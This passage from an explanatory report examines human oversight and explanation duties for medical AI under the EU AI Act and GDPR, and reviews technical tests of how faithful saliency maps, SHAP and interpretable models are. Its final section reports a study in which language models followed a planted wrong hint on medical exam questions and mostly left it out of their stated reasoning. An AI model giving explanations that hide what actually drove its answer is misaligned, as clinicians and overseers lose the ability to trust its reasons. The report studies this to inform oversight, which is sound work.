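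Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been met. This covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. The manufacturer of the chest X-ray program may sell it as an aid to a full reading, knowing that a hurried radiologist will sometimes look only at the marked regions. Skipping the rest of the image seems a clear example of foreseeable misuse, so a warning in the manual may not be enough.

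Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The manufacturer can build the measures into the product, specify them for the hospital to carry out, or do both. For example, it could program the software to hide its marks until the radiologist has recorded an opinion, or it could leave the marks visible and instruct hospitals to have radiologists read each image first. The instruction works only if the hospital enforces it.

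Paragraph 4 lists five things the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The right-hand column gives examples from the chest X-ray program.

| Paragraph | The overseer must be able to | For example |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | Know that it often misses nodules behind the heart, and notice a jump in marks after the hospital buys a new X-ray machine |
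| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Realise that an unmarked image invites a quicker look |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 8 out of 10 does not mean an 80% chance of cancer |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Dismiss a mark, or report a nodule that has none |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Switch the program off and read the images without it |

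The list corresponds fairly well to the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. Overriding and stopping give the overseer causal power, and understanding and interpreting give epistemic access. But only the clause on automation bias concerns self-control, and it addresses awareness, which does not help an exhausted overseer. The list also does not mention time, so a radiologist with 60 seconds for each scan could formally have all five abilities but too little time to use them. Paragraph 4 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it requires the manufacturer to enable these abilities but does not require anyone to use them.

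Switching off a diagnostic program is usually safe because the hospital can go back to reading images as it did before, provided it still has enough radiologists. If it has cut staff because the program clears the normal images, switching the program off creates a backlog, and the safe state that Article 14(4)(e) requires no longer exists. The manufacturer can provide the stop button, but whether it is safe to use depends on how many radiologists the hospital keeps.

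Overriding a system can be dangerous. MDCG gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical robot, which should be designed so that a person cannot intervene in a critical part of an operation if that would leave the patient at risk. This is in some tension with Article 14(4)(d), which provides for a power to override "in any particular situation", though the words "as appropriate and proportionate" allow some flexibility. A radiologist who dismisses a correct mark can also harm a patient, but there is usually time for a colleague to look again.

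Paragraph 5 is the only part of Article 14 that requires people to confirm individual outputs. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before the deployer acts on it. There are exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 has no similar requirement for a cancer diagnosis, and the double reading of mammograms comes from screening policy, not the AI Act.

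The Act requires that people can oversee the system effectively, not that a clinician approve every diagnosis. This leaves room for software that clears normal mammograms unseen, provided the oversight is proportionate to the software's autonomy. Monitoring a whole site's cancer detection and recall rates, as Vara does, might qualify. Article 14(4)(d) remains a difficulty, because nobody can override the result for a particular woman if nobody has looked at her images. A manufacturer could argue that the hospital can decide in advance which women the software should not handle. Whether this is enough will depend on how authorities and courts interpret proportionality.

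### What the hospital must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals, as deployers, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A consultant radiologist has the competence. A junior doctor working at night may have less authority in practice, because they can reject the program's output but have to justify the decision to a senior colleague in the morning. A nurse who receives sepsis alerts may be expected to act on them without being allowed to change the treatment.

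The duty in Article 26(2) to provide necessary support could apply to the 60-second schedule. If that support includes enough time to disagree with the software, a hospital that allows only a minute for each scan is arguably in breach. The hospital would probably argue that staffing is its own affair, because the Act sets no minimum reading time and Article 26(3) preserves its freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the manufacturer's oversight measures. The better reading is that Article 26(3) does not cancel the duty in Article 26(2), so the hospital must still support its radiologists, though it can choose how.

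Article 26(1) also obliges the hospital to use the system according to the manufacturer's instructions, which gives those instructions more legal force than most manuals have. If they require radiologists to look at the X-ray before displaying the marks, a hospital that shows the marks first is breaking a legal duty. Vague instructions give the hospital much less to follow.

The hospital must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. A hospital would have trouble meeting this requirement if it analyzed small children's chest X-rays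 with a program designed for adults.

Hospitals must tell their staff before introducing a high-risk system. Article 26(11) does not require them to tell patients, because it covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A patient could therefore have an X-ray read with the help of such a system and not be told, unless national law or the hospital's policy requires it.

### How much explanation the Act requires

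The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Interpreting an output does not necessarily require an explanation of how the software arrived at it. A doctor can interpret a blood test by comparing the result with the normal range, without knowing how the laboratory's analyser works.

Article 13 also lists what the instructions for use must contain. Most of the items are transparency in the ordinary sense: the intended purpose, the tested level of accuracy, circumstances that may reduce it, known risks, the oversight measures, and maintenance. The instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of patients, but only "when appropriate". Article 13(3)(b)(iv) requires them to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining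 its output. Information that helps deployers interpret the output is also required only "where applicable". Article 14(4)(c) mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account, and only if they are available.

On the most natural reading of the Act, a manufacturer must describe any explanation feature the system has but need not add one. If every high-risk system had to explain its outputs, the Act's phrase "where applicable" would have no purpose. On this reading, an opaque chest X-ray program could comply without a saliency map, provided its instructions made clear what the scores mean and how often they are wrong.

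In the joint guidance, MDCG says that transparency and explainability are "not only expectations but binding obligations" for high-risk medical AI. It expects deployers to be able to understand the logic, limitations and behaviour of the AI in a device, and manufacturers to include interpretation tools. It also says the design must let deployers understand how the system reaches its outputs. For a neural network with millions of parameters, that is far more than Article 13 explicitly requires.

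The guidance is not binding, so it cannot create a duty that the regulations do not contain. According to its disclaimer, it is not a Commission document, and no body except the EU's Court of Justice can interpret EU law with binding force. It may still have considerable influence, because MDCG wrote it partly for manufacturers and notified bodies. A cautious manufacturer will probably add some kind of explanation to avoid an argument.

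Article 13(2) requires the instructions for use to be correct, but neither Article 13 nor Article 14 expressly requires an on-screen explanation to be faithful to what the model did. A manufacturer under pressure to show explainability could therefore add an attractive overlay that gives the radiologist little information about why the program marked a nodule.

A requirement to tell clinicians how often an alarm is right in their own hospital would be more useful. Article 13 requires the level of accuracy and its metrics, which a manufacturer could supply as sensitivity and specificity alone. Deployers arguably also need the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right, to interpret the output. The Act does not explicitly require it, and the manufacturer may not know the local figure.

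### What a patient can ask for

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer makes based on a high-risk system's output. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without knowing why they were made.

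This right does not cover most diagnostic devices. The European Commission's *Article 86* limits it to high-risk systems "listed in Annex III", and the chest X-ray program is high-risk only through Annex I. A patient whose cancer the program and the radiologist both missed cannot use Article 86 to find out what part the program played. Emergency departments may be an exception, because Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients. A device that decides which patients a doctor sees first could fall under both annexes, and Article 86 would then seem to apply. It is less clear whether software that only moves an urgent scan up a radiologist's list counts as patient triage.

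The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may give patients more than the AI Act does. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Decisions that use health data are exempt only if the patient has given explicit consent or a law allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. AlgoSoc describes the AI Act's right to an explanation as overshadowed by this older right.

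Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a radiologist actually examines the X-ray and decides, the decision is not solely automated, and the patient gets no explanation of the software under these provisions. The Court of Justice made that argument harder to rely on in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores banks use to decide on loans. It argued that the bank made the decision and that it only supplied a score. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency would not count as having decided anything.

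By analogy with *SCHUFA*, a radiologist's signature might not take a diagnosis outside Article 22 if the radiologist almost always follows the program. The analogy is imperfect because in *SCHUFA* one company passed a score to another, whereas a hospital runs the software and makes the decision itself, so there may be no gap in legal protection to close. The argument is easier to make for software that clears mammograms with no radiologist present, because that looks like a solely automated decision, and wrongly telling a woman that her mammogram is normal surely affects her significantly.

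The Court gave more detail on what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be sufficient. If the company considered the information a trade secret, it had to submit it to the authority or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

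The phrase "actually applied" comes close to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. Article 13 of the AI Act does not expressly require this. For a simple risk score, a hospital could meet the standard by telling the patient, for example, that a normal blood pressure would have kept the score below the threshold. Meeting it for an image is much harder, because a patient would learn nothing from being told that the result would have been different if several thousand pixels had been darker.

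Patients have the strongest right to an explanation of the software when no clinician has made a real decision, and they lose that right when one has. This makes sense if the clinician can give the reasons instead, but less sense if the clinician relied on a score that neither clinician nor patient can explain.

### Whether awareness of automation bias is enough

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14(4)(b) is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found no explanation in the legislative history for why it names only automation bias. The European Parliament had earlier warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement and miss chances to practise their skills, and that keeping a human in the loop is not always a feasible correction. The final recitals do not repeat this warning.

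They see a mismatch between who causes automation bias and who has to deal with it. The manufacturer controls the interface and the instructions. The hospital controls the workload, training, working environment and choice of overseers, all of which can also affect how far people rely on a system. But the Act mentions automation bias only among the manufacturer's duties. In the 60-second reading room, the manufacturer would have to warn the radiologist about over-reliance, but the hospital that set the schedule would have no explicit duty to address it.

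Laux and Ruschemeier suggest closing the gap by reading Articles 14 and 26 together. Article 26(2) requires overseers to be competent, trained and supported. Since Article 14 treats automation bias as a threat to oversight, that competence should include knowing about the bias. Hospitals would then also have to help overseers stay aware of it, as far as they control its causes. This is plausible, though Laux and Ruschemeier present it as an interpretation and don't claim that the text compels it.

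A manufacturer could try to comply by adding a warning about automation bias to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk of this and argue that it would not be enough, because Article 14(1) requires oversight to be effective. They think the manufacturer must take measures that make automation bias less likely. The opposing argument is that Article 14(4)(b) requires only that people be enabled to remain aware of the bias, and a warning arguably does that.

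Device law partly supports the stricter view. MDCG treats human oversight as a form of risk management, in which manufacturers must first reduce risks through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on information for safety. A warning about automation bias counts as information for safety, so if the manufacturer could reduce the bias by changing when the marks appear on the screen, it should do that before relying on a warning in the manual. Only experiments with clinicians can show whether such a change works.

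Making people more sceptical also has a drawback. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a manufacturer worried about Article 14(4)(b) has an incentive to encourage overseers to correct the output too often, for example by displaying doubts about it. The hospital and the people affected would bear the consequences of the unnecessary corrections. This could easily do more harm than good when the software is very accurate, as the earlier calculations showed. The Act does not mention people's tendency to trust software too little.

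Although a breach can lead to a substantial fine, the clause will also be difficult to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. One wrong decision does not prove automation bias, since a radiologist who misses a nodule that the software also missed might well have missed it without the software. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical kind of evidence for now. An expert could look at what the manufacturer told the overseers, or check the time stamps of their decisions for fairly persuasive signs of inattention, such as four hundred reports signed a few seconds apart.

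Laux and Ruschemeier also note that proving bias requires knowing the right answer, which is often disputed in areas such as fair hiring. Bias is easier to prove in diagnosis, because a biopsy or the later course of the illness often shows who was right. But hospitals rarely do a biopsy on a patient whose scan looked normal to both the software and the radiologist, so the errors that matter most may take years to appear. Laux and Ruschemeier want future harmonised standards, the technical specifications that manufacturers can follow to show compliance, to refer to current research on automation bias.

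### What the July 2026 amendment changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, kept medical devices in Section A of Annex I, so the Act's oversight rules still apply to them directly. Its main effect on devices is to delay the duties for systems that are high-risk through Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* also gives the 2028 date for the hospital's duties. Recital 40 of the amending regulation is confusing because it mentions only 2 August 2026, the original date for Annex III systems. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) correctly gives the delays as sixteen months for Annex III and twelve for Annex I.

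Many products will have longer than that. Article 111(2) of the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Under Recital 39 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, one unit on the market is enough to qualify, so if the manufacturer of the chest X-ray program lawfully sells a single copy before the deadline, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the new requirements. However, the 2024 Act set a final date of August 2030 for systems intended for use by public authorities, which may matter to some public hospitals.

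This exemption may not last long for software, since manufacturers regularly retrain and update their models, and a significant design change brings the full set of duties. It also gives manufacturers a reason to leave a poor interface alone, because improving it to reduce automation bias could end the exemption.

The amendment also addresses overlap between the AI Act and device law. Under the new Article 2(13), device law may take precedence over specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where it already provides equivalent or better protection, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must first adopt delegated acts (detailed rules made under powers in the main law) by 2 August 2027, specifying which systems and requirements are affected and on what conditions.

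Articles 13 and 14 are within that range, so the Commission could in principle limit the transparency and oversight requirements for diagnostic devices. It would have to show that the MDR or IVDR already contains equivalent requirements. This should be fairly easy for general risk management and documentation, but hard for human oversight. Device law requires manufacturers to reduce errors in use, but MDCG acknowledges that the MDR and IVDR do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. Article 26 is outside the range, so the Commission cannot use this mechanism to reduce the hospital's duty to appoint competent overseers.

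Training requirements became weaker. Article 4 originally obliged providers and deployers of all AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 4 applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so it is one of the few provisions that cover class I and in-house devices. For high-risk devices, Article 26(2) will still require overseers to have the necessary competence and training, so a hospital would struggle to comply by offering a course that nobody attends, even though this might satisfy Article 4.

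A separate proposal may bring a bigger change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December 2025, would simplify the MDR and IVDR and amend Annex I of the AI Act. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), it would move medical devices from Section A to Section B. The July 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B but not medical devices, and its recitals still list the MDR and IVDR as Section A laws. Moving devices was therefore still only a proposal when the amended Act took effect.

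If Parliament and the Council adopted the proposal in that form, Articles 13, 14 and 26 would no longer apply directly to a device that is high-risk only through Annex I. The treatment of machinery gives some idea of what might replace them. By August 2028, the Commission must add requirements to the machinery rules that match the AI Act's, including those on transparency and human oversight, but it does not have to include those in Article 26. If devices followed the same model, manufacturers would still have to design software that a radiologist can oversee, but the AI Act would no longer require the hospital to give that radiologist the authority and support to do so.

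## Technical tests of explanation methods

The AI Act does not expressly require an on-screen explanation to match what the model did. Researchers can test this match, called faithfulness, without involving clinicians, but in medicine they seldom do. Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 62 studies that added explanations to decision support and found very little testing of faithfulness. The studies most often used SHAP, which divides a risk score among the items in a patient's record. Radiology and pathology studies often used Grad-CAM, which colours parts of an image.

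### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* (2017). It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded in each part of the image. In ResNet-18, the small network mentioned earlier, the last layer of filters produces 512 maps, each a 7-by-7 grid for an image of the usual input size.

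To show which parts of a chest X-ray raised the score for pneumonia, Grad-CAM follows these steps:

1. Run the network and take its score for pneumonia, $y$.
2. For every cell of every feature map, calculate the gradient, which is how fast $y$ would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each map to get that map's weight.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the results cell by cell.
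5. Set negative totals to zero, stretch the grid to the size of the X-ray and colour it.

If $A^k_{ij}$ is the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of map $k$, and each map has $Z$ cells, the weight and the final heat are

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Suppose there are only two maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3. In one cell, the maps have values of 4 and 2, so the weighted total is 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4 and the cell gets a colour. In another, they have values of 1 and 5, so the total is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, which the method sets to zero. The second cell counted against pneumonia, but on the screen it looks the same as a cell that had no effect.

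The picture is also much coarser than it looks. A chest X-ray covers roughly 40 cm, so each of the 7 cells across it is nearly 6 cm wide, while a lung nodule may measure 1 cm. The coloured area has a smooth outline because the last step stretches the picture.

### How Shapley values divide a risk score

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a fair way to divide a team's winnings when its members contribute unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the idea to model predictions under the name SHAP. When a model predicts a patient's risk, the items in the patient's record are the team members, and the winnings are the difference between the predicted risk and a baseline.

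Let $v(S)$ be the model's prediction when it knows only the items in the set $S$, and let $N$ be the set of all $n$ items. The Shapley value of item $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the change in the prediction from adding item $i$ to the items already known. The fraction in front averages that change over every possible order of adding the items.

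A hypothetical sepsis model uses two inputs, the patient's age and their lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The baseline risk is 0.10. The model predicts a risk of 0.30 from lactate alone, 0.20 from age alone, and 0.60 from both.

| Order of arrival | Lactate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then age | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
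| Age, then lactate | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Lactate therefore gets 0.30 and age 0.20, which add up to the full rise of 0.50 from the baseline. The calculation doesn't test whether the predicted risk of 0.60 is right. Lactate and age would get the same values if the patient's true risk were 0.15.

A doctor who sees two bars of 0.30 and 0.20 also cannot tell how the model reached its result. Taken separately, the two items would add only 0.20 and 0.10. The model adds the other 0.20 because it treats high lactate in an older patient as especially dangerous, and the method splits that 0.20 equally between them.

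Most models cannot run on the lactate alone, so the software fills in missing items, such as age, from a set of reference patients and averages the predictions. The baseline would probably be higher if those patients came from intensive care rather than an ordinary ward, and the same model would produce different Shapley values for the same person. The number of possible combinations of items also doubles with each added item and passes a billion at 30, so the software usually takes a sample of them. Faster exact methods exist for decision trees.

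### Heatmaps from scrambled networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple way to detect unfaithful heatmaps. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and made a new map at each stage. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that depends on the network should change beyond recognition. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared their maps with those from properly trained networks.

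Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed, but two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same picture after the upper layers were randomized. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs and the border of the heart, and a doctor could easily mistake the result for a sensible explanation.

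In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one of collapsed lungs and one of pneumonia. They checked whether each method found the abnormality, whether its maps changed when the network's weights were randomised, and whether separately trained networks gave similar maps. Every method failed at least one test. Five of the eight failed the randomisation test on collapsed lungs, and two failed it on pneumonia.

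Arun and colleagues scored how well the maps located the abnormality, with 1 being perfect. On collapsed lungs, the maps scored between 0.024 and 0.224, compared with 0.404 for a network built to outline them. On pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, compared with 0.596 for the specialised network. This comparison is a little unfair, because the specialised networks had learned from outlines drawn by people, while the networks being explained had only learned whether the disease was present. The randomisation failures are more damaging because this difference in training doesn't explain them.

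Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, compared how well seven saliency methods and radiologists located ten findings, using three network designs. One group of radiologists drew the reference outlines and another provided the human benchmark. Grad-CAM did better than most of the other methods, but all seven located the findings significantly worse than the radiologists did. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small findings and those with complicated shapes, as expected given the large grid cells in its maps. Grad-CAM also located findings better when the network was more confident, so a radiologist would get the poorest maps when the network was least sure.

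### Why a heatmap on the tumour can still mislead

Much of this early work measured localisation, the overlap between the highlighted area of a heat map and an abnormality that a radiologist has outlined. This measure is convenient because radiologists can outline abnormalities, but nobody can outline the pixels the network used. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which proposes a new method related to Grad-CAM, points out that overlap penalises a faithful map if the classifier relied on the surroundings. For example, a faithful map of the wolf detector that relied on snow would highlight the snow and fail a test of overlap with the animal.

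The opposite mistake, in which the map highlights the tumour but the network uses something outside it, matters more to patients. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a widely used set of brain scans in which a model can predict the type of tumour from information outside the tumour. Developers can also train a network to keep its heatmap inside the outlined lesion (explanation regularisation). This training produces the map a radiologist hopes to see, but it does not establish that the pixels inside the outline influence the output most.

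A deletion test measures more directly how much the pixels highlighted by a heat map influence the network's score. The researcher removes pixels from hottest to coolest and records how quickly the score falls. If blanking out the hottest tenth of an X-ray cuts the pneumonia score from 0.9 to 0.3, while blanking out a random tenth leaves it at 0.85, the network used something in the highlighted area. An insertion test starts with a blank image and adds the hottest pixels first.

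These tests are also flawed, because an X-ray with grey holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall mostly because of the holes rather than the loss of what they cover. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, reviews attempts to fix this. In one benchmark, researchers retrained the network after deleting the pixels ranked most important, and several explanation methods did about as well as a random ranking. Later work showed that filling the holes with a fixed value can distort such results, and proposed more natural-looking fillings. For vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches, it is better to block the patches inside the network, but medical researchers do not commonly do this yet.

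Adebayo's check is still in use. *SVD-Fusion CAM* reports it alongside localisation and deletion scores, because a method can score well on both of those while depending very little on the model.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested the heatmaps that accompany newer vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. These heatmaps often show the model's attention, meaning how much weight it gives each part of the image as it produces words. They divided each chest X-ray into a grid of 256 patches, hid one patch at a time and recorded how much the answer weakened. They then compared these measured effects with the heatmap.

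For three versions of MedGemma, a Google model for medical text and images, the image patches that the heatmaps highlighted more strongly had slightly less effect on the answer. The correlations ranged from −0.17 to −0.05, and were about 0.06 on a second set of X-rays, so the heatmaps probably carried almost no information about which patches mattered. They also highlighted the radiologist's box around the finding less often than boxes placed elsewhere at random. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so no heatmap could have explained its answers.

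As a control, Sadanandan and Behzadan applied Grad-CAM to two ordinary X-ray classifiers, and the maps located abnormalities significantly better than shuffled maps did. They conclude that the vision-language heatmaps are at fault, not the test. Grad-CAM did beat chance, but its contrast with the vision-language heatmaps is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Only about 21% of the heat from one classifier fell inside the radiologist's outline, which is no better than the best MedGemma map. In the insertion test, the same classifier's map scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random map.

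A model can also use the right region while its heatmap fails to show it. Hiding the area a radiologist had boxed had a large effect on the answers of the chest X-ray model CheXagent in one image collection but no clear effect in another. Hiding parts of the image is a more reliable test than inspecting the heatmap, although if a disease is visible in many places, the model may still detect it when any single patch is hidden.

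### What a developer can learn from many cases

The best argument for post hoc explanations comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups announced software that could recognise the disease on a chest X-ray. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, trained networks in the same way. On X-rays from the same sources as the training data, a network had over a 99% chance of scoring a random infected patient above a random uninfected one. On X-rays from a hospital outside the training data, the chance was below 80%.

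DeGrave and colleagues used two kinds of explanation to find out which features a network relied on when it diagnosed infection from X-rays. Saliency maps often highlighted the edges of the images and the letters that technicians place there to mark the left or right side. A second network redrew X-rays so that the diagnostic network would change its answer, and the changes included the letters and the position of the shoulders. The infected and uninfected patients in the training data had come from different sources, so any feature that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis. The researchers then edited these features in real X-rays and confirmed that the diagnostic network's score changed.

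The test in a new hospital would have exposed the failure even without the explanations, but they identified the cause, which a developer needs to know to collect better data. Even *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which calls on researchers to give up post hoc explanation as a way of earning users' trust, accepts that the tools are useful for debugging.

A clinician who sees one patient's map can learn much less about a network than a developer who sees many. Suppose that a sound network's maps highlight the letters in 5% of X-rays by accident, while those of a network that relies on the letters do so in 40%. A developer who looks at 1,000 maps will find about 50 in the first case and 400 in the second, so the two networks are easy to tell apart. If a clinician thinks there is a 10% chance that the hospital's software has this fault, a single map that highlights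 the letters raises that chance to 47%, and one that does not lowers it only to about 7%.

Even a clinician who was certain that the network was reading the letters on the X-ray would not know whether its diagnosis was wrong for this patient, because such a network is often right. Developers do not have to settle that question, since they know the correct diagnoses for their test images and can edit an X-ray and run the network on it again. They can also tolerate many poor maps, because a map only has to suggest a possible fault for them to test.

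Developers can also miss shortcuts that a network has learned. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on shortcuts. Explanations were of little use for finding a shortcut that the person did not already suspect, especially one with no obvious location, such as a blurred background. DeGrave and colleagues were fortunate that letters at the edge of an X-ray are easy to notice.

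### Models that people can follow

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues against relying on post hoc explanations because they must sometimes be wrong about the model. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. If explanations are right 90% of the time, the user is left unsure whether a particular one is wrong.

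Afroogh and colleagues similarly define post hoc explanations as either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This definition seems too strong, because an explanation can leave out most of a model and still be true. In the sepsis example, it is accurate to say that the model would have given 0.20 if its only input had been the patient's age. Rudin's argument works best against explanations that claim to cover the whole decision.

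Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful in themselves, such as age or blood pressure, simple models often do as well as complicated ones. One of Rudin's examples is a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences, which predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (Struck, Ustun and colleagues, 2017) describes a score that Rudin helped to build for the risk of seizures in hospital patients. A doctor looks for six features, five of them on the recording of the patient's brain waves, and adds up the points, so anyone who doubts the result can repeat these steps. A total of 0 corresponds to a risk of about 5%, and a total of 5 to about 88%.

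Linear models and decision trees often lack the capacity to handle images, according to Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*. Researchers have therefore looked for neural networks with an intermediate stage that people can read.

A concept bottleneck model first estimates named features, then calculates the diagnosis from those estimates alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used one to grade arthritis on knee X-rays from features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. It was about as accurate as an ordinary neural network. A doctor can check each estimate against the X-ray, for example by looking for the bone spur, and correct it if it is wrong. The model then recalculates the grade, and in the study such corrections made the grades more accurate.

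A prototype model compares parts of a new image with typical examples from its training data and bases its result on the similarities. *A Case-Based Interpretable Deep Learning Model for Classification of Mass Lesions in Digital Mammography* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) describes one that assesses the edges of breast masses, since a spiky edge suggests cancer. Radiologists had marked the relevant details on a small share of the training images, which made the network less likely to use anything else. The model was at least as accurate as opaque networks on about 1,100 images. But it only classified masses that somebody had already found, which is easier than searching a whole mammogram.

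Both designs are interpretable only from the readable stage onwards. An ordinary neural network still estimates the concepts or measures the similarities, so a doctor can see that the model found a bone spur but not how it did so. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues also showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that concept estimates can carry information unrelated to the concepts they are named after. For example, the difference between a 70% and a 72% probability of a bone spur might encode something else about the image that helps the model predict the grade.

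Prototypes have a similar weakness. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* that the similarity a network computes can differ greatly from the similarity a person sees. Changes that a person would hardly notice, including ordinary image compression, could alter which examples the network matched. A radiologist shown two spiky edges side by side would assume that the spikes were the reason for the match, but the network may have matched them on something else.

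Another obstacle is that specialists have to label every concept in thousands of images and must know in advance which concepts matter. The case for interpretable models is therefore much stronger for risk scores than for scans. A hospital that buys an opaque sepsis score should at least ask how a simple score performs on the same patients.

### Planting a cue in the question

Language models offer a different kind of explanation because they can write out reasons in plain English. Many first work through a problem in a long draft, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, then give a shorter visible answer with its own justification. The reasons read like a colleague's, but the model produces them the same way as any other text, so they can also be unfaithful.

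To test whether a model's stated reasons include what influenced its answer, researchers usually ask a medical question, then ask it again with an extra sentence such as "most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". If the model switches to A, the extra sentence is very probably the cause. The researchers then check whether the stated reasons mention it. If they mention only the patient's symptoms, they leave out what changed the answer. Researchers can also remove a fact that the reasons describe as important and check whether the answer changes.

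*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. When the question included a hint naming a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Accuracy fell from 92% to 27% for ChatGPT, from 86% to 17% for Claude and from 89% to 15% for Gemini. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

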